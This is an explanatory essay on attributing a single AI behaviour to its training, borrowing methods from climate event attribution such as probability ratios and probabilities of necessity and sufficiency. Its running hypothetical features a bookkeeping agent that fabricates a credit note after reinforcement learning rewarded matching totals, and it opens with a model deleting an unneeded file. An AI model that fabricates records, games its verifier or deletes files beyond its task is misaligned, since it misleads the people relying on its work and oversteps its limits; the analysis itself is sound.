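# Attributing a single surprising AI behaviour to its causes in training

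## What does it mean for training to cause one behaviour?

Causal attribution for an AI model means trying to establish which parts of its training were responsible for something it did. The question usually comes up after a surprise. For example, a model that has handled thousands of similar requests deletes a file it had no reason to touch, or makes up a document, and its developer wants to know whether a particular body of training data or stage of training was behind it. Climate scientists face a similar problem after a single heatwave or flood, and they address it by estimating how probable such an event is with and without a suspected cause. Whether investigators can make similar estimates for a single AI incident depends on how a model acquires its behaviour.

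### How training makes a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights start out random, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and training adjusts them. A program reads a stretch of text and computes a penalty, called the loss, from the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In the simplest case the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program then computes the gradient, which lists how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of text. The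 model's later behaviour results from a very long series of these adjustments, and nobody writes a rule such as "do not invent documents" into it.

Developers train models in stages, and each stage starts from the weights the last one produced. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents the whole sequence for a family of open models. The team pretrained the largest, which has 375 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Pretraining accounts for most of the computing power. The team then continued training in the same way on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material.

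After pretraining, a model continues text fluently but suits few practical tasks. Later stages shape how it responds to people. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on demonstrations, each pairing an instruction with a good response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives a formula for this objective that counts only the response tokens. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes methods that first train a separate reward model on people's preferences, then adjust the language model to earn a high reward. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

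In reinforcement learning, the model acts and the training program scores the result. The K2 Team had its model work in software sandboxes, use a search engine and interact with simulated users. An automatic verifier scored each outcome, and the program updated the weights to make successful actions more likely. The team did this separately for five kinds of work, merged the five resulting models by combining their weights, and only then ran supervised fine-tuning. So the order of stages varies between developers, and a behaviour in a finished model may come from several branches of training.

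Developers also save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. The K2 Team published 380 of them across its six models. Checkpoints let an investigator see when a behaviour first appeared, or restart training from one of those points.

### Where chance enters

A number called the seed fixes the random choices made in training. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared fifty training runs of small language models, ten seeds at each of five sizes. Runs of the same size shared their code, data and settings and differed only in the starting weights and in how the program shuffled and packed the text. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, except in two runs where the loss had suddenly spiked during training. But agreement between runs on individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect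 agreement. A single surprising behaviour is much more like one answer than an average, so two models with similar test scores may well differ in whether they would have produced it.

The models in that comparison had at most 410 million parameters, and larger models may differ less from seed to seed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger models became more similar again late in training, while those of the smallest models did not. They also found that models from different seeds agree more on frequent words than on rare ones. If behaviour follows the same pattern, the random seed matters most for the unusual behaviours that prompt investigations.

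Even training runs that use the same seed can produce different models. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in varying order, and rounding makes the last digits of the sum depend on that order. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites experiments by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit in the starting weights led to vastly different final models. Engineers can prevent much of this variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a system that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly by recording the random choices and replaying them. It adds that exact repetition generally fails across different hardware or software versions, and that the cost of retraining is a bigger obstacle for large language models.

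Chance plays a part again when people use the model. Training does not determine which user types a request, or whether a particular file is missing or a particular web page is online that day.

Randomness also enters when the model produces an answer. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate procedure draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers can flatten or sharpen the probabilities with a setting called temperature, or restrict the draw to the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the procedure always takes the most probable token, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that some variation remains, again because of the hardware. In a long task, one different token near the start can lead to a different series of actions.

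How much each source of variation matters depends on what is measured. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked twelve models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and a hundred answers to each. Differences between models accounted for 41% of the variation in how original the ideas were, differences between prompts for 36%, and repeated sampling for 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 51%, 4% and 34%. Because the models came from different companies, the experiment doesn't show how much models trained with the same recipe would differ by chance.

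An invented case shows how the sources combine. A company uses an AI agent (a model that can operate software as well as write) to reconcile its invoices each month. One month the totals differ by 40 euros, and the agent makes up a credit note to close the gap. Suppose that four in ten models trained by this recipe would have the tendency to do so, that one month in twenty has such a gap, and that a model with the tendency invents a note in 3 out of 100 attempts at such a month. If the model and the situation are independent of each other, the probability of an invented note in any one month is a sum over all the models that the recipe could have produced and all the situations they could meet:

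P(event) = Σ P(model) × P(situation) × P(event | model, situation)

In this example, the probability is 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.0006. For the model the company actually has, it is 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.0015. For that model in that month, it is 0.03. All three figures are correct, but the largest is fifty times the smallest, so anyone who states the probability of an AI incident has to say what they are holding fixed.

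### Several causes at once

The situation, the model's disposition and its training all caused the invented credit note, and these explanations are compatible. A manager had told the agent not to stop until the books balanced, and the accounting software allowed it to issue credit notes. Without that permission, there would have been no note. The model also had a disposition, a standing tendency to fill gaps in the books with invented paperwork. A model without it would have reported the missing 40 euros. This disposition came from reinforcement learning, where the verifier checked only whether totals matched, so invented paperwork scored as well as honest work. We can suppose that the tendency would never have formed if the verifier had inspected the paperwork.

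Accident investigators in fields such as aviation are used to tracing such chains, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts their methods. In its account, choices in training and design predispose an agent to fail, the circumstances of use trigger the failure, and an error in how the agent handles the task is the cause closest to the harm. Its category of design choices includes the developer's standing instructions and the surrounding software as well as training, so a question about training alone needs finer distinctions. The paper also accepts that the boundaries between its categories are not sharp, and advises analysts to classify a factor in whichever way best points to a remedy. That is sensible for preventing the next incident, but less helpful for deciding whether the verifier was responsible, because the answer depends on what would have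 happened with a different verifier, however the factor is classified.

An outcome can have several causes, each of them fully a cause. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, give the example of Ted, who smoked for twenty years beside a polluted road and developed lung cancer. They recommend calling smoking "a cause" of the cancer rather than "the cause", because smoking and pollution can both be causes, and the probabilities that each was a cause can add up to more than 1. Likewise, showing that the manager's instruction caused the credit note does not show that the training wasn't also a cause.

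### What a cause does, and what caused this

A causal claim can be about a kind of event, as in "Drowsy driving causes crashes", or about particular events, as in "The drought caused the famine". *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022), which gives both examples, calls the first type causation and the second token causation. Plainer names are general and single-case causation. Philosophers dispute whether these are two relations or whether general claims merely sum up many single cases.

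AI developers mostly make general claims about the effects of training. The K2 Team, for instance, reports that extensive training on long tasks makes small models prone to repeating themselves in loops, and it added a short extra stage of training to counter this. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives such claims an exact form. A training recipe is everything about the training that the developer controls, and the effect of one change to it is the expected outcome under the altered recipe minus the expected outcome under the original. Measuring this directly would take repeated training runs, which nobody can afford for the largest models, and the result would still be a difference between averages.

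Courts have had to decide whether a drug harmed a particular person, which its average effect leaves open. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer in the United States, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, use the suit to distinguish the general claim that Lipitor can cause diabetes from the individual claim that it caused a particular woman's diabetes. The women had to prove both. The court found the general claim unproven for the lower doses but open to consideration at 80 milligrams. In the two individual cases chosen for closer attention, it held that causation could not be established.

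A smaller example from Dawid, Musio and Murtas shows why the individual claim is harder. Suppose a large, well-run trial finds that 30% of people with a headache recover after taking aspirin and 12% recover without it. If Ann has a headache and is deciding whether to take aspirin, this is all the information she needs. But if she has already taken it and her headache has gone, the trial can't tell her whether the aspirin was the cause. Some of the people who recovered on aspirin would have recovered anyway, and the trial can't show whether Ann is one of them. She knows that she took the aspirin and that she recovered, and the only unknown is how the two events are related. To say anything about that, we have to say what would have happened if she hadn't taken the aspirin.

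To say that part of training caused a behaviour is to make a counterfactual claim that the behaviour would not have occurred if that part had been absent or different. Courts call this the "but for" test, and the philosopher David Lewis built the best-known theory of causation on it in 1973. For AI, the factual training run is the one that took place, and the counterfactual run is the same one with the suspected cause removed or changed. The answer can depend on which alternative an investigator chooses and how they define the outcome. Dawid and Musio ask whether a patient's 80-milligram dose should be compared with 40 milligrams or none, and whether the outcome is diabetes at any time or diabetes within a year. In the credit note case, an investigator has to decide whether the alternative to the flawed verifier is a better verifier or no reinforcement learning at all, and whether the outcome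 is this note, any invented document or any concealed discrepancy.

Comparing training with and without a change also requires deciding what to hold fixed. The usual rule is to hold fixed everything that is not downstream of the change, but in training that leaves very little. A change to an early batch alters every later checkpoint, and in reinforcement learning it also alters the later training data, because the model's own actions produce them. Keeping the seed preserves the starting weights, but the same random draws are then applied to different probabilities, and it is doubtful whether that still counts as the same luck. Dawid and Musio regard the choice of what two worlds share as "a matter of imagination rather than science". A developer with enough money can at least train another model without the suspected data and observe its behaviour, whereas a doctor cannot give a patient the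 last three years again without the drug.

The "but for" test can also miss a real cause. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a terminally ill patient dies of an accidental morphine overdose a little before the disease would have killed her. She would have died without the overdose, yet nearly everyone agrees that it killed her. Training data contain many possible backup causes like the disease. If the demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning had also contained invented credit notes, repairing the verifier might have changed nothing, and the test would wrongly rule out the verifier as a cause. Difficulties like this are part of why three decades of discussion cast doubt on whether Lewis's account was adequate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) records in its entry on counterfactual theories.

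Climate scientists avoid some of this difficulty by asking for two probabilities instead of a yes or no. For the credit note, these would be the probabilities that the model invents a document after training with the flawed verifier and after training with a sound one. Both are forward-looking, in that they describe what a training recipe tends to produce. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) points out that one can answer a forward-looking question by comparing two probability distributions, even when it concerns a single individual. But the developer's question is backward-looking, because it starts from a note that already exists. It is unclear whether anyone can estimate the two probabilities for a real model, and how much they would reveal about this one note.

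## How do climate scientists attribute a single extreme event?

In extreme event attribution, climate scientists treat a heatwave or flood as one draw from all the weather that could have occurred, and ask how greenhouse gas emissions have changed the odds of such an event. The idea goes back to a flood in Oxford.

### From a flood to a heatwave

In January 2003 the River Thames rose to within 30 centimetres of Myles Allen's kitchen door. Allen, a climate scientist, had just heard a weather service representative say on the radio that global warming might make such floods more frequent, but that nobody could attribute this one to past emissions. Tandon (2024) recounts the episode in *Q&A*, a history of the field for the website Carbon Brief. Allen was writing an article for *Nature* at the time, *Liability for climate change* (2003), in which he asked whether attribution was impossible in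 principle or only beyond the science of the day. He also asked whether anyone would ever be able to sue for damage to the climate.

Researchers had already linked the gradual rise in global temperature to human activity, but they avoided discussing individual disasters. According to *Connecting extreme weather events to climate change* (Wehner, 2023), most would say only that an event was consistent with what they expected.

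A few months after the flood, an exceptionally hot summer killed tens of thousands of people in Europe. In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) wrote that whether human influence had caused the heatwave in a simple deterministic sense was "an ill-posed question", because chance alone could have produced almost any such event. They asked instead how much human influence had raised the heatwave's probability.

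To do that, they needed an event definition, a rule for deciding which summers count as the same kind of event. They took the average summer temperature over a large part of Europe and set a threshold of 1.6°C above the 1961–90 average. Only the summer of 2003 had passed it since the record began in 1851. They then used a climate model, a program that calculates the movement of heat, air and water around the globe from the laws of physics. They simulated one world with human influence and another with only natural influences, such as volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. Because weather is chaotic, simulations that start slightly differently produce different summers, and only some of them pass the threshold. Researchers use a set of such runs, called an ensemble, to estimate how probable an event is under given conditions.

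Stott and colleagues concluded, with more than 90% confidence, that human influence had at least doubled the probability of a summer above the threshold. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives their central estimate as a factor of 4, with a range from 2 to 10. Researchers now call this factor the probability ratio, PR = p1/p0, where p1 is the event's probability in the factual world and p0 is its probability in the counterfactual one. Some studies convert it into a fraction of attributable risk, 1 − p0/p1, which is 75% when the ratio is 4.

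The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, held in its fourth assessment report (2007) that scientists could not attribute an individual extreme to outside influences, but might attribute a change in the probability of such events. Allen still made this distinction when he spoke to Transition Culture (2014) about a study of floods in Britain in the autumn of 2000. He said that greenhouse gases had roughly doubled the risk, with a wide margin of uncertainty, and that it made no sense to ask whether climate change was to blame for a random event like a flood.

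### A heatwave study step by step

Early studies often appeared long after public interest in an event had passed. World Weather Attribution, an international group of researchers founded in 2015, publishes its results within days or weeks. It doesn't wait for peer review of each study, but it follows a peer-reviewed method, which Philip, Kew and colleagues (2020) set out in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses*. For example, the group studied a heatwave in south-eastern Australia in January 2026, when temperatures passed 40°C in Melbourne and Sydney and medical emergencies in Melbourne rose by 25%.

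Climate scientists first decide whether to study an event. Philip and colleagues advise choosing events by their impact on people, never by the expected answer, and checking that suitable models and long enough records exist.

Next they define the event by choosing a variable, an area and a length of time. Afternoon temperatures suit a heatwave that mainly harms outdoor labourers, while a three-day average may suit places where most victims are elderly people indoors. World Weather Attribution's *Climate change eclipses La Niña cooling in Australia to drive extreme heatwave* (2026) defined the event by the average daily maximum temperature over the three hottest days in the worst-affected part of the south-east. Any three days at least that hot would count as such an event.

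The third step uses weather records to estimate how rare the event is and whether it has become more common. Extremes are too scarce for simple counting to give a precise answer, so researchers fit a curve to them. For the highest value in each year, Philip and colleagues use the generalised extreme value distribution:

P(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here P(x) is the probability that the hottest three days of a year average no more than x. The location μ determines where the yearly maxima tend to lie, the scale σ determines how widely they vary, and the shape ξ determines how fast the probability falls in the tail. When ξ is negative, as is usual for temperature, the yearly maximum has an upper limit.

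Global warming enters as a covariate, a second quantity on which the curve depends. For heat, the researchers assume that warming moves the whole curve without changing its spread or shape:

μ = μ0 + αT′

T′ is the change in global average temperature, smoothed over four years, and α is the number of degrees that local extremes rise for each degree of global warming. Researchers can evaluate the fitted curve for any year. The probability of exceeding the observed temperature is p1 with today's T′ and p0 with the T′ of the late nineteenth century. The same fit gives the change in intensity, α(T′1 − T′0), which is how much cooler an equally rare event would have been in the earlier climate. For rainfall, researchers assume that extremes grow by a percentage rather than a fixed amount.

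To measure the uncertainty, the researchers draw years at random from the record, allowing repeats, and refit the curve. They do this about a thousand times. For the rain that flooded southern Louisiana in August 2016, Philip and colleagues report a probability ratio of 2.8, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 3.8, and a 17% increase in intensity.

A fit of this kind shows that extremes have changed along with global temperature, but it can't show why. For instance, air pollution and irrigation matter as much as global warming for heat in India, and changes in the roughness of the land surface seem to matter more than warming for European winter storms. So researchers also use climate models, in which they can change only the greenhouse gases.

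Before using a model, climate scientists check that it can represent the event. They look first at its resolution, because a model that divides the world into 200-kilometre squares cannot represent a tropical cyclone. They then check whether its extremes have realistic statistics, and finally whether those extremes arise from the right physical causes. Philip and colleagues recommend starting with a large set of models, partly because many fail these checks and partly because any single model understates the uncertainty.

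The models that pass supply the factual and counterfactual ensembles. Some simulate the ocean and atmosphere together and vary only the emissions. Others use sea surface temperatures as an input, which makes their oceans more like those at the time of the event. Each model produces its own estimates of p1, p0 and the change in intensity, and the researchers combine these with the observational estimates in a weighted average. When the models disagree by more than natural variability can explain, the researchers widen the uncertainty range around the average.

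For the Australian heatwave, the combined estimate was that such heat had become about 5 times as likely and 1.6°C hotter. *Climate change made Australian heatwave five times more likely*, from the research centre 21st Century Weather, reports that an event like this now happens about once every 5 years and would previously have happened about once every 25, so p1 is 0.2, p0 is 0.04 and PR is 5. World Weather Attribution thinks the combined estimate is probably too low, because climate models systematically show a smaller change than observations do.

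The same study estimated that a weak La Niña, a natural periodic cooling of the tropical Pacific, had the opposite effect, making the heat 20% to 45% less likely and lowering temperatures by 0.3°C to 0.5°C. Several causes can therefore have separate probability ratios for one event, some above 1 and some below.

The last two steps of the protocol are to study who was exposed and how vulnerable they were, and to publish the results. In Australia, many elderly people did not remember the official heat alerts or did not act on them, which p1 and p0 do not measure.

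### When researchers hold the weather pattern fixed

A probability ratio covers every kind of weather that could produce three equally hot days. In the storyline approach, researchers take the pattern of winds and pressure that actually occurred as given and ask how much global warming intensified its effects.

To study a storm, Wehner explains, researchers simulate the "event that was" and the "event that might have been", which is the same storm in a cooler world. From three studies of Hurricane Harvey, which stalled over Houston in 2017, he derives a best estimate that climate change increased its rainfall by 19%. Other teams use past weather instead of simulations. *Climate change amplified the exceptional March 2026 North America heatwave* (2026), from the French climate laboratory LSCE, compares similar circulation patterns from 1950–1987 and 1988–2025, so that differences in temperature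 mostly reflect the warmer climate.

Storylines explain more about the event, but they don't show how often to expect it, since warming may also change how often the weather pattern occurs. Philip and colleagues also warn that the observed conditions were close to ideal for producing the extreme, so almost any change to them, even further warming, can make it less likely in the simulation. They advise simulating a warmer world as well. If the event is more probable today than in both the cooler and the warmer world, part of the apparent effect comes from holding those conditions fixed.

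Researchers can also choose how much of the weather to hold fixed. Nicholas Leach and colleagues studied the heatwave of June 2021 in the Pacific north-west of America, where some places broke their temperature records by more than 6°C. They ran a weather forecasting model with and without the influence of climate change. Forecasts begun three days before the peak closely reproduced the actual heatwave, while those begun two to four months earlier produced many different versions of that June's weather. Leach told Tandon that a longer lead time moves a study from the storyline approach towards the probabilistic one. The credit note example involved the same choice, since the probability depended on whether the model and the month were held fixed.

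Leach's team estimated that climate change made the 2021 heatwave 1.3°C hotter and 8 times as likely. World Weather Attribution, using its usual method, had estimated that climate change made it at least 150 times as likely. Both teams found a large effect, but their likelihood figures give very different impressions of how much warming mattered.

*Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning* (2026) combines the two approaches by estimating probability ratios for a given weather pattern. Its analysis of 11 August 2003, the peak of the European heatwave, suggested that atmospheric circulation largely drove the event and that other factors amplified it. Earlier research had pointed to dry soil and warm seas. The paper notes that these contributions would have been difficult to separate in a purely probabilistic study, but its own results depend on a relationship between pressure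 patterns and temperature learned from a single climate model.

### The Russian heatwave of 2010

In July 2010 western Russia had its hottest July on record by a wide margin. In 2011 Randall Dole and colleagues concluded that the heat was mainly natural in origin. They found that a persistent high-pressure system had blocked the normal movement of weather, and that July temperatures in the region had shown no clear warming over the previous 130 years. Later that year, Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou analysed Moscow's temperature record and found that recent warming had made a new July record about five times as likely. They estimated an 80% probability that the 2010 record would not have occurred without warming, and wrote that their result contradicted Dole's.

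Friederike Otto and colleagues showed in 2012 that both conclusions could be right. Dole's team had asked how much of the heatwave's magnitude was due to climate change, while Rahmstorf and Coumou had asked how much climate change had altered the chance of a record. Using a large ensemble of simulations, Otto's team found that natural variability accounted for most of the magnitude, but such a severe heatwave had become about three times as likely between the 1960s and the 2000s.

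Suppose that a month is 5°C hotter than normal, and that warming supplied 1°C of the excess and natural variability the other 4°C. If each extra degree makes such a month three times rarer, that 1°C also tripled the probability of reaching the observed temperature. Warming then accounts for two-thirds of the probability, even though it supplied only one-fifth of the excess heat.

The reconciliation leaves a disagreement about magnitude. In a storyline study that Tandon describes, Linda van Garderen's team concluded that the 2003 and 2010 heatwaves would have been 2.5°C to 4°C cooler without climate change. Her team attributed much more of the heat to climate change than Dole's team did.

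### Objections and replies

Critics point out that the answer depends heavily on how researchers define the event. Averaging over a larger area, for example, smooths out local variation and tends to raise the probability ratio. The temperature threshold matters too. Suppose the extreme-value formula has a scale of 1.5°C, a shape of −0.2 and a shift of 1.6°C, values chosen here to match the Australian frequencies. It then gives one year in 5 with warming and one in 25 without. For a heatwave 2°C hotter, it gives one year in 42 with warming and one in about 830 without, so the ratio rises from 5 to 20 although the shift is still 1.6°C. For a heatwave 4°C hotter, the probability without warming is zero, so the ratio is infinite.

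| Temperature threshold | With warming | Without warming | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 1 year in 5 | 1 year in 25 | 5 |
| 2°C higher | 1 year in 42 | 1 year in 830 | 20 |
| 4°C higher | 1 year in 2,600 | never | infinite |

Philip and colleagues found such a case in the Dutch town of De Bilt, where the hottest day of 2018 exceeded the fitted upper limit for 1900. This made the probability ratio infinite, but that result rested on several assumptions, so they preferred to call the event extremely unlikely in the earlier climate. They generally answer the objection by choosing the definition for its relevance to the damage or the rarity of the weather, and writing down their reasons. Reporting the change in intensity as well helps because, as Wehner notes, it depends much less on how rare the event was.

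The choice of counterfactual affects the answer in a similar way. World Weather Attribution's *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026) found that the hot days of June 2026 would have been about 2°C cooler in the climate of 2003 and about 3.5°C cooler in that of 1976.

Another objection is that researchers choose events to study because they were extreme, so including a very hot event in the statistical fit makes the upward trend look steeper. Philip and colleagues usually leave the event out of the fit and require only that the fitted curve give it a probability above zero. With this method, they are asking whether someone could have known before the event that its odds had changed.

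Selection also distorts the overall picture. Warming has made some extremes, such as cold spells, rarer, so they attract fewer studies. World Weather Attribution uses fixed criteria to limit its own discretion, which makes it harder to pick only convenient cases. Truthout's *2025 ranked as one of worlds hottest years* (2025) reports that 157 events in 2025 qualified by causing more than 100 deaths, harming more than half of an area's population or leading to a state of emergency. The group studied 22 events that year. According to Outlook India's *2025 Extreme Weather Pushed Millions to Adaptation Limits* (2025), climate change had made 17 of them more severe or more likely, and the results for the other 5 were inconclusive. Even with fixed criteria, 17 out of 22 is not an estimate for extreme weather in general.

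Unreliable models and short records are a more serious difficulty. A simple calculation gave heat like that of the 2011 Texas summer a return time of 66 million years in the counterfactual climate. A century or so of data is too little to check such a figure, so Wehner recommends reporting a lower bound, in this case that climate change made the heat at least 16 times as likely. In Africa's Sahel, a study of the 2022 drought found no effect of climate change on rainfall. Otto, who worked on the study, said the data might be poor, the team might have chosen the wrong measure, or there might be no effect, and they could not tell which.

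Even for heat, models and observations can disagree widely. In Imperial College London's *Climate change increases heat health risks from 2026's May and June heatwaves* (2026), observational data indicate that the night-time temperatures would have been essentially impossible without human-caused warming, but in the climate models such heatwaves had become only 3 to 7 times as likely.

Researchers reply by using several models and methods, and by limiting their claims to events the models can simulate adequately. The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), a news release on a major American review of the field, reports the highest confidence for extreme heat, extreme cold and large-scale heavy rain, and the lowest for thunderstorms and tornadoes. The review recommends using more than one approach for each event. Leach argues that probabilistic studies often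 miss a real effect because errors in simulated winds hide it, and that storylines avoid much of this problem. Other researchers have criticised storylines for finding an effect where there is none.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and persistent critic of the field, argues that scientists cannot attribute single events to climate change. He reasons that climate is a statistical summary of weather over decades, so a change in climate cannot cause a particular storm. In his view, scientists must first detect a lasting change in the record for that type of event, and only then look for what caused that change.

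The founders of the field accept part of this. Stott and colleagues called the question of simple causation ill-posed, and their result applies to all summers above a threshold, including 2003. But the cause they studied was a change in greenhouse gases, which physically alter how the atmosphere holds heat, so it does not matter whether a statistical summary can cause anything. On detection, Philip and colleagues point out that an event's probability may change before the trend stands out from natural variation, in which case requiring a clear trend would produce a false negative. This is correct, but where the record shows no trend, the conclusion depends entirely on models, which are not good enough for some kinds of event. Better models would not solve the separate problem of how much a change in probability reveals about one event.

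### Attribution with machine learning

Some researchers now replace or supplement physical simulations with machine learning, which needs less computation and can handle events that climate models represent poorly. The method has to predict what would have happened under conditions that may lie outside its training data. Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025), in *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, tested how well this works for California wildfires.

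The researchers used records of 17,910 fire days from 2003 to 2020. On 380 of these, a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres. They trained five kinds of machine-learning model to predict the probability of such growth from the weather, vegetation and terrain. Then they replaced the temperatures with pre-industrial ones, adjusted the dryness of the air and vegetation to match, and left the wind, rain and land unchanged. They compared the predictions for the real and altered conditions to estimate how much warming had contributed to the risk on each day.

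The models were about equally good at telling extreme days from ordinary ones. Yet on 41.84% of the extreme days, some models estimated that warming had raised the risk and others that it had lowered it. Across all the extreme days together, every model estimated that warming had raised the risk, by a factor of 1.22 to 1.40. Chou and colleagues explain that the data do not determine the probability for an individual day, so models can match the overall record equally well and still differ on any one case. Each side in a lawsuit over a particular fire could therefore choose a model that supported its argument.

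To measure the estimates' error, the researchers also created artificial data with known probabilities. Pre-industrial conditions overlapped considerably with the observed ones, and the models' average predicted probability was off by only 0.0008. In a very hot scenario for the end of this century, the overlap was much smaller and the error rose to 0.0068.

The usual test scores were poor indicators of attribution error because they mainly measure whether a model ranks dangerous days above safe ones, whereas a probability ratio needs the probabilities themselves to be right. A direct check of those probabilities correlated strongly with attribution error in the pre-industrial comparison (0.87) but only weakly in the hot scenario (0.23). Chou and colleagues therefore recommend using machine learning only where the counterfactual stays close to the training data, reporting results from several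 models, and estimating the effect over many events instead of one.

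## What does a fraction of attributable risk tell us about one event?

Chou and colleagues advise estimating an effect over many events, which is little help to a company with one invented credit note in its books. A probability ratio describes a class of events. How much we can learn from it about any one event depends on how the cause works, and we can't fully work that out from the two probabilities.

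### A share of the probability

Suppose the developer could estimate both probabilities for the credit note case. Let the event be that a model invents at least one document during a simulated year of bookkeeping. The probability is p1 = 0.20 for models trained with the flawed verifier and p0 = 0.05 for models trained with a sound one. Then:

PR = p1/p0 = 0.20/0.05 = 4

FAR = 1 − p0/p1 = 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 0.75

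The flawed verifier made the event four times as likely (PR = 4), so without it the event's probability would fall by three-quarters (FAR = 0.75). Either figure can be calculated from the other, since FAR = 1 − 1/PR.

The 75% is the verifier's share of the probability of the credit note, not of the note itself, which either exists or doesn't. When an event does have a size, a cause's share of the size can differ from its share of the probability, as in the Russian heatwave example. The fraction also doesn't establish a 75% chance that the verifier was responsible for this particular note. That would be a claim about what would have happened in one case, and it needs its own definition.

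### Necessary and sufficient causes

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, supplied two such definitions. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the event would not have happened without the cause, given that both did happen. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the cause would have produced the event, given that neither happened. If X is the cause, Y is the actual outcome, Y1 is the outcome with the cause and Y0 is the outcome without it, then:

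PN = P(Y0 = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

PS = P(Y1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015) brought these definitions into climate science in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*. They illustrate the difference with a man who fires a gun in a seemingly deserted place and hits someone a kilometre away. The victim would be unhurt if the man had not fired, so PN is close to 1. But a shot from that distance almost never hits anyone, so PS is close to 0.

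We can see what p1 and p0 imply about either quantity by imagining two models trained from each of 100 seeds, one with the flawed verifier and one with the sound verifier. Of the 100 models trained with the flawed verifier, 20 invent documents, compared with 5 of the 100 trained with the sound one. We can't tell from these totals how many of the 5 seeds are also among the 20, so the table shows the two extremes.

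| Outcome for a given seed | Flawed verifier never prevents the event | Flawed verifier prevents it as often as the totals allow |
|---|---|---|
| Event with either verifier | 5 | 0 |
| Event only with the flawed verifier | 15 | 20 |
| Event only with the sound verifier | 0 | 5 |
| No event with either verifier | 80 | 75 |
| Probability of necessity | 15/20 = 0.75 | 20/20 = 1 |
| Probability of sufficiency | 15/95 = 0.158 | 20/95 = 0.211 |

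PN concerns the 20 models that had the flawed verifier and invented something. PS concerns the 95 that had the sound verifier and did not. In general, when p1 is larger than p0, the bounds are:

1 − p0/p1 ≤ PN ≤ min[1, (1 − p0)/p1]

(p1 − p0)/(1 − p0) ≤ PS ≤ min[1, p1/(1 − p0)]

The fraction of attributable risk is the lower bound on PN. PN equals this bound if the cause never prevents the event, a condition Pearl calls monotonicity. Tian and Pearl (2000) proved that narrowing bounds of this kind requires further assumptions. More training runs would make the estimates of p1 and p0 more precise, but PN could still lie anywhere from 0.75 to 1.

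The bounds also require an unconfounded cause: nothing else that affects the event can also influence whether the cause is present. Pearl uses an invented lawsuit to show how much this matters. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients die when doctors give them a drug and 14 of 1,000 die without it, so FAR is only 0.125. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who take the drug die, as do 28 of the 1,000 who avoid it. Judging by the trial, about 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. Those who avoided it account for 28 deaths, so the 2 deaths among users are in excess of the number expected without the drug. If the drug never prevents a death, it was necessary for both of these deaths, and PN is 1.

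The trial's figure was correct for patients assigned the drug at random and badly wrong for those who chose it. Comparisons between released AI models can mislead in the same way. Developers often add corrective data because a model has already misbehaved, so the data may be correlated with misbehaviour it didn't cause. Retraining avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which runs get the data.

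A cause can easily be nearly necessary but far from sufficient, because PN depends mainly on how rare the event is without the cause, and PS on how common it is with the cause. For the European summer of 2003, Hannart and colleagues use p1 = 0.008 and p0 = 0.0008, illustrative values from within wide ranges, which give a PN of 0.9 and a PS of 0.0072. They conclude that emissions were very likely a necessary cause of the heatwave and almost certainly not a sufficient one. Most unusual events similarly require several conditions that, even together, would usually not produce them.

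The answer can depend on how the event is defined. If the event is at least one such summer in 200 years, Hannart and colleagues find that PN and PS are both about 0.8, although they acknowledge that their calculation unrealistically treats the climate as constant over that period. Similarly, a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per task is almost certain to occur at least once in a million independent tasks. Training that gives a model this tendency is therefore nearly sufficient to cause an incident somewhere among the developer's customers, but far from sufficient to cause one for a particular customer.

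Hannart and colleagues argue that climate scientists have been too cautious in saying only that emissions changed the odds of an event. If PN is 0.9, emissions probably caused the heatwave, in the sense that it would not have happened without them. Their argument assumes that emissions never prevent a heatwave, which is questionable in a chaotic atmosphere, where a warmer world would have had different weather that summer. Their conclusion holds without this assumption, because 0.9 would still be a lower bound on PN, but it depends on good estimates of p1 and p0.

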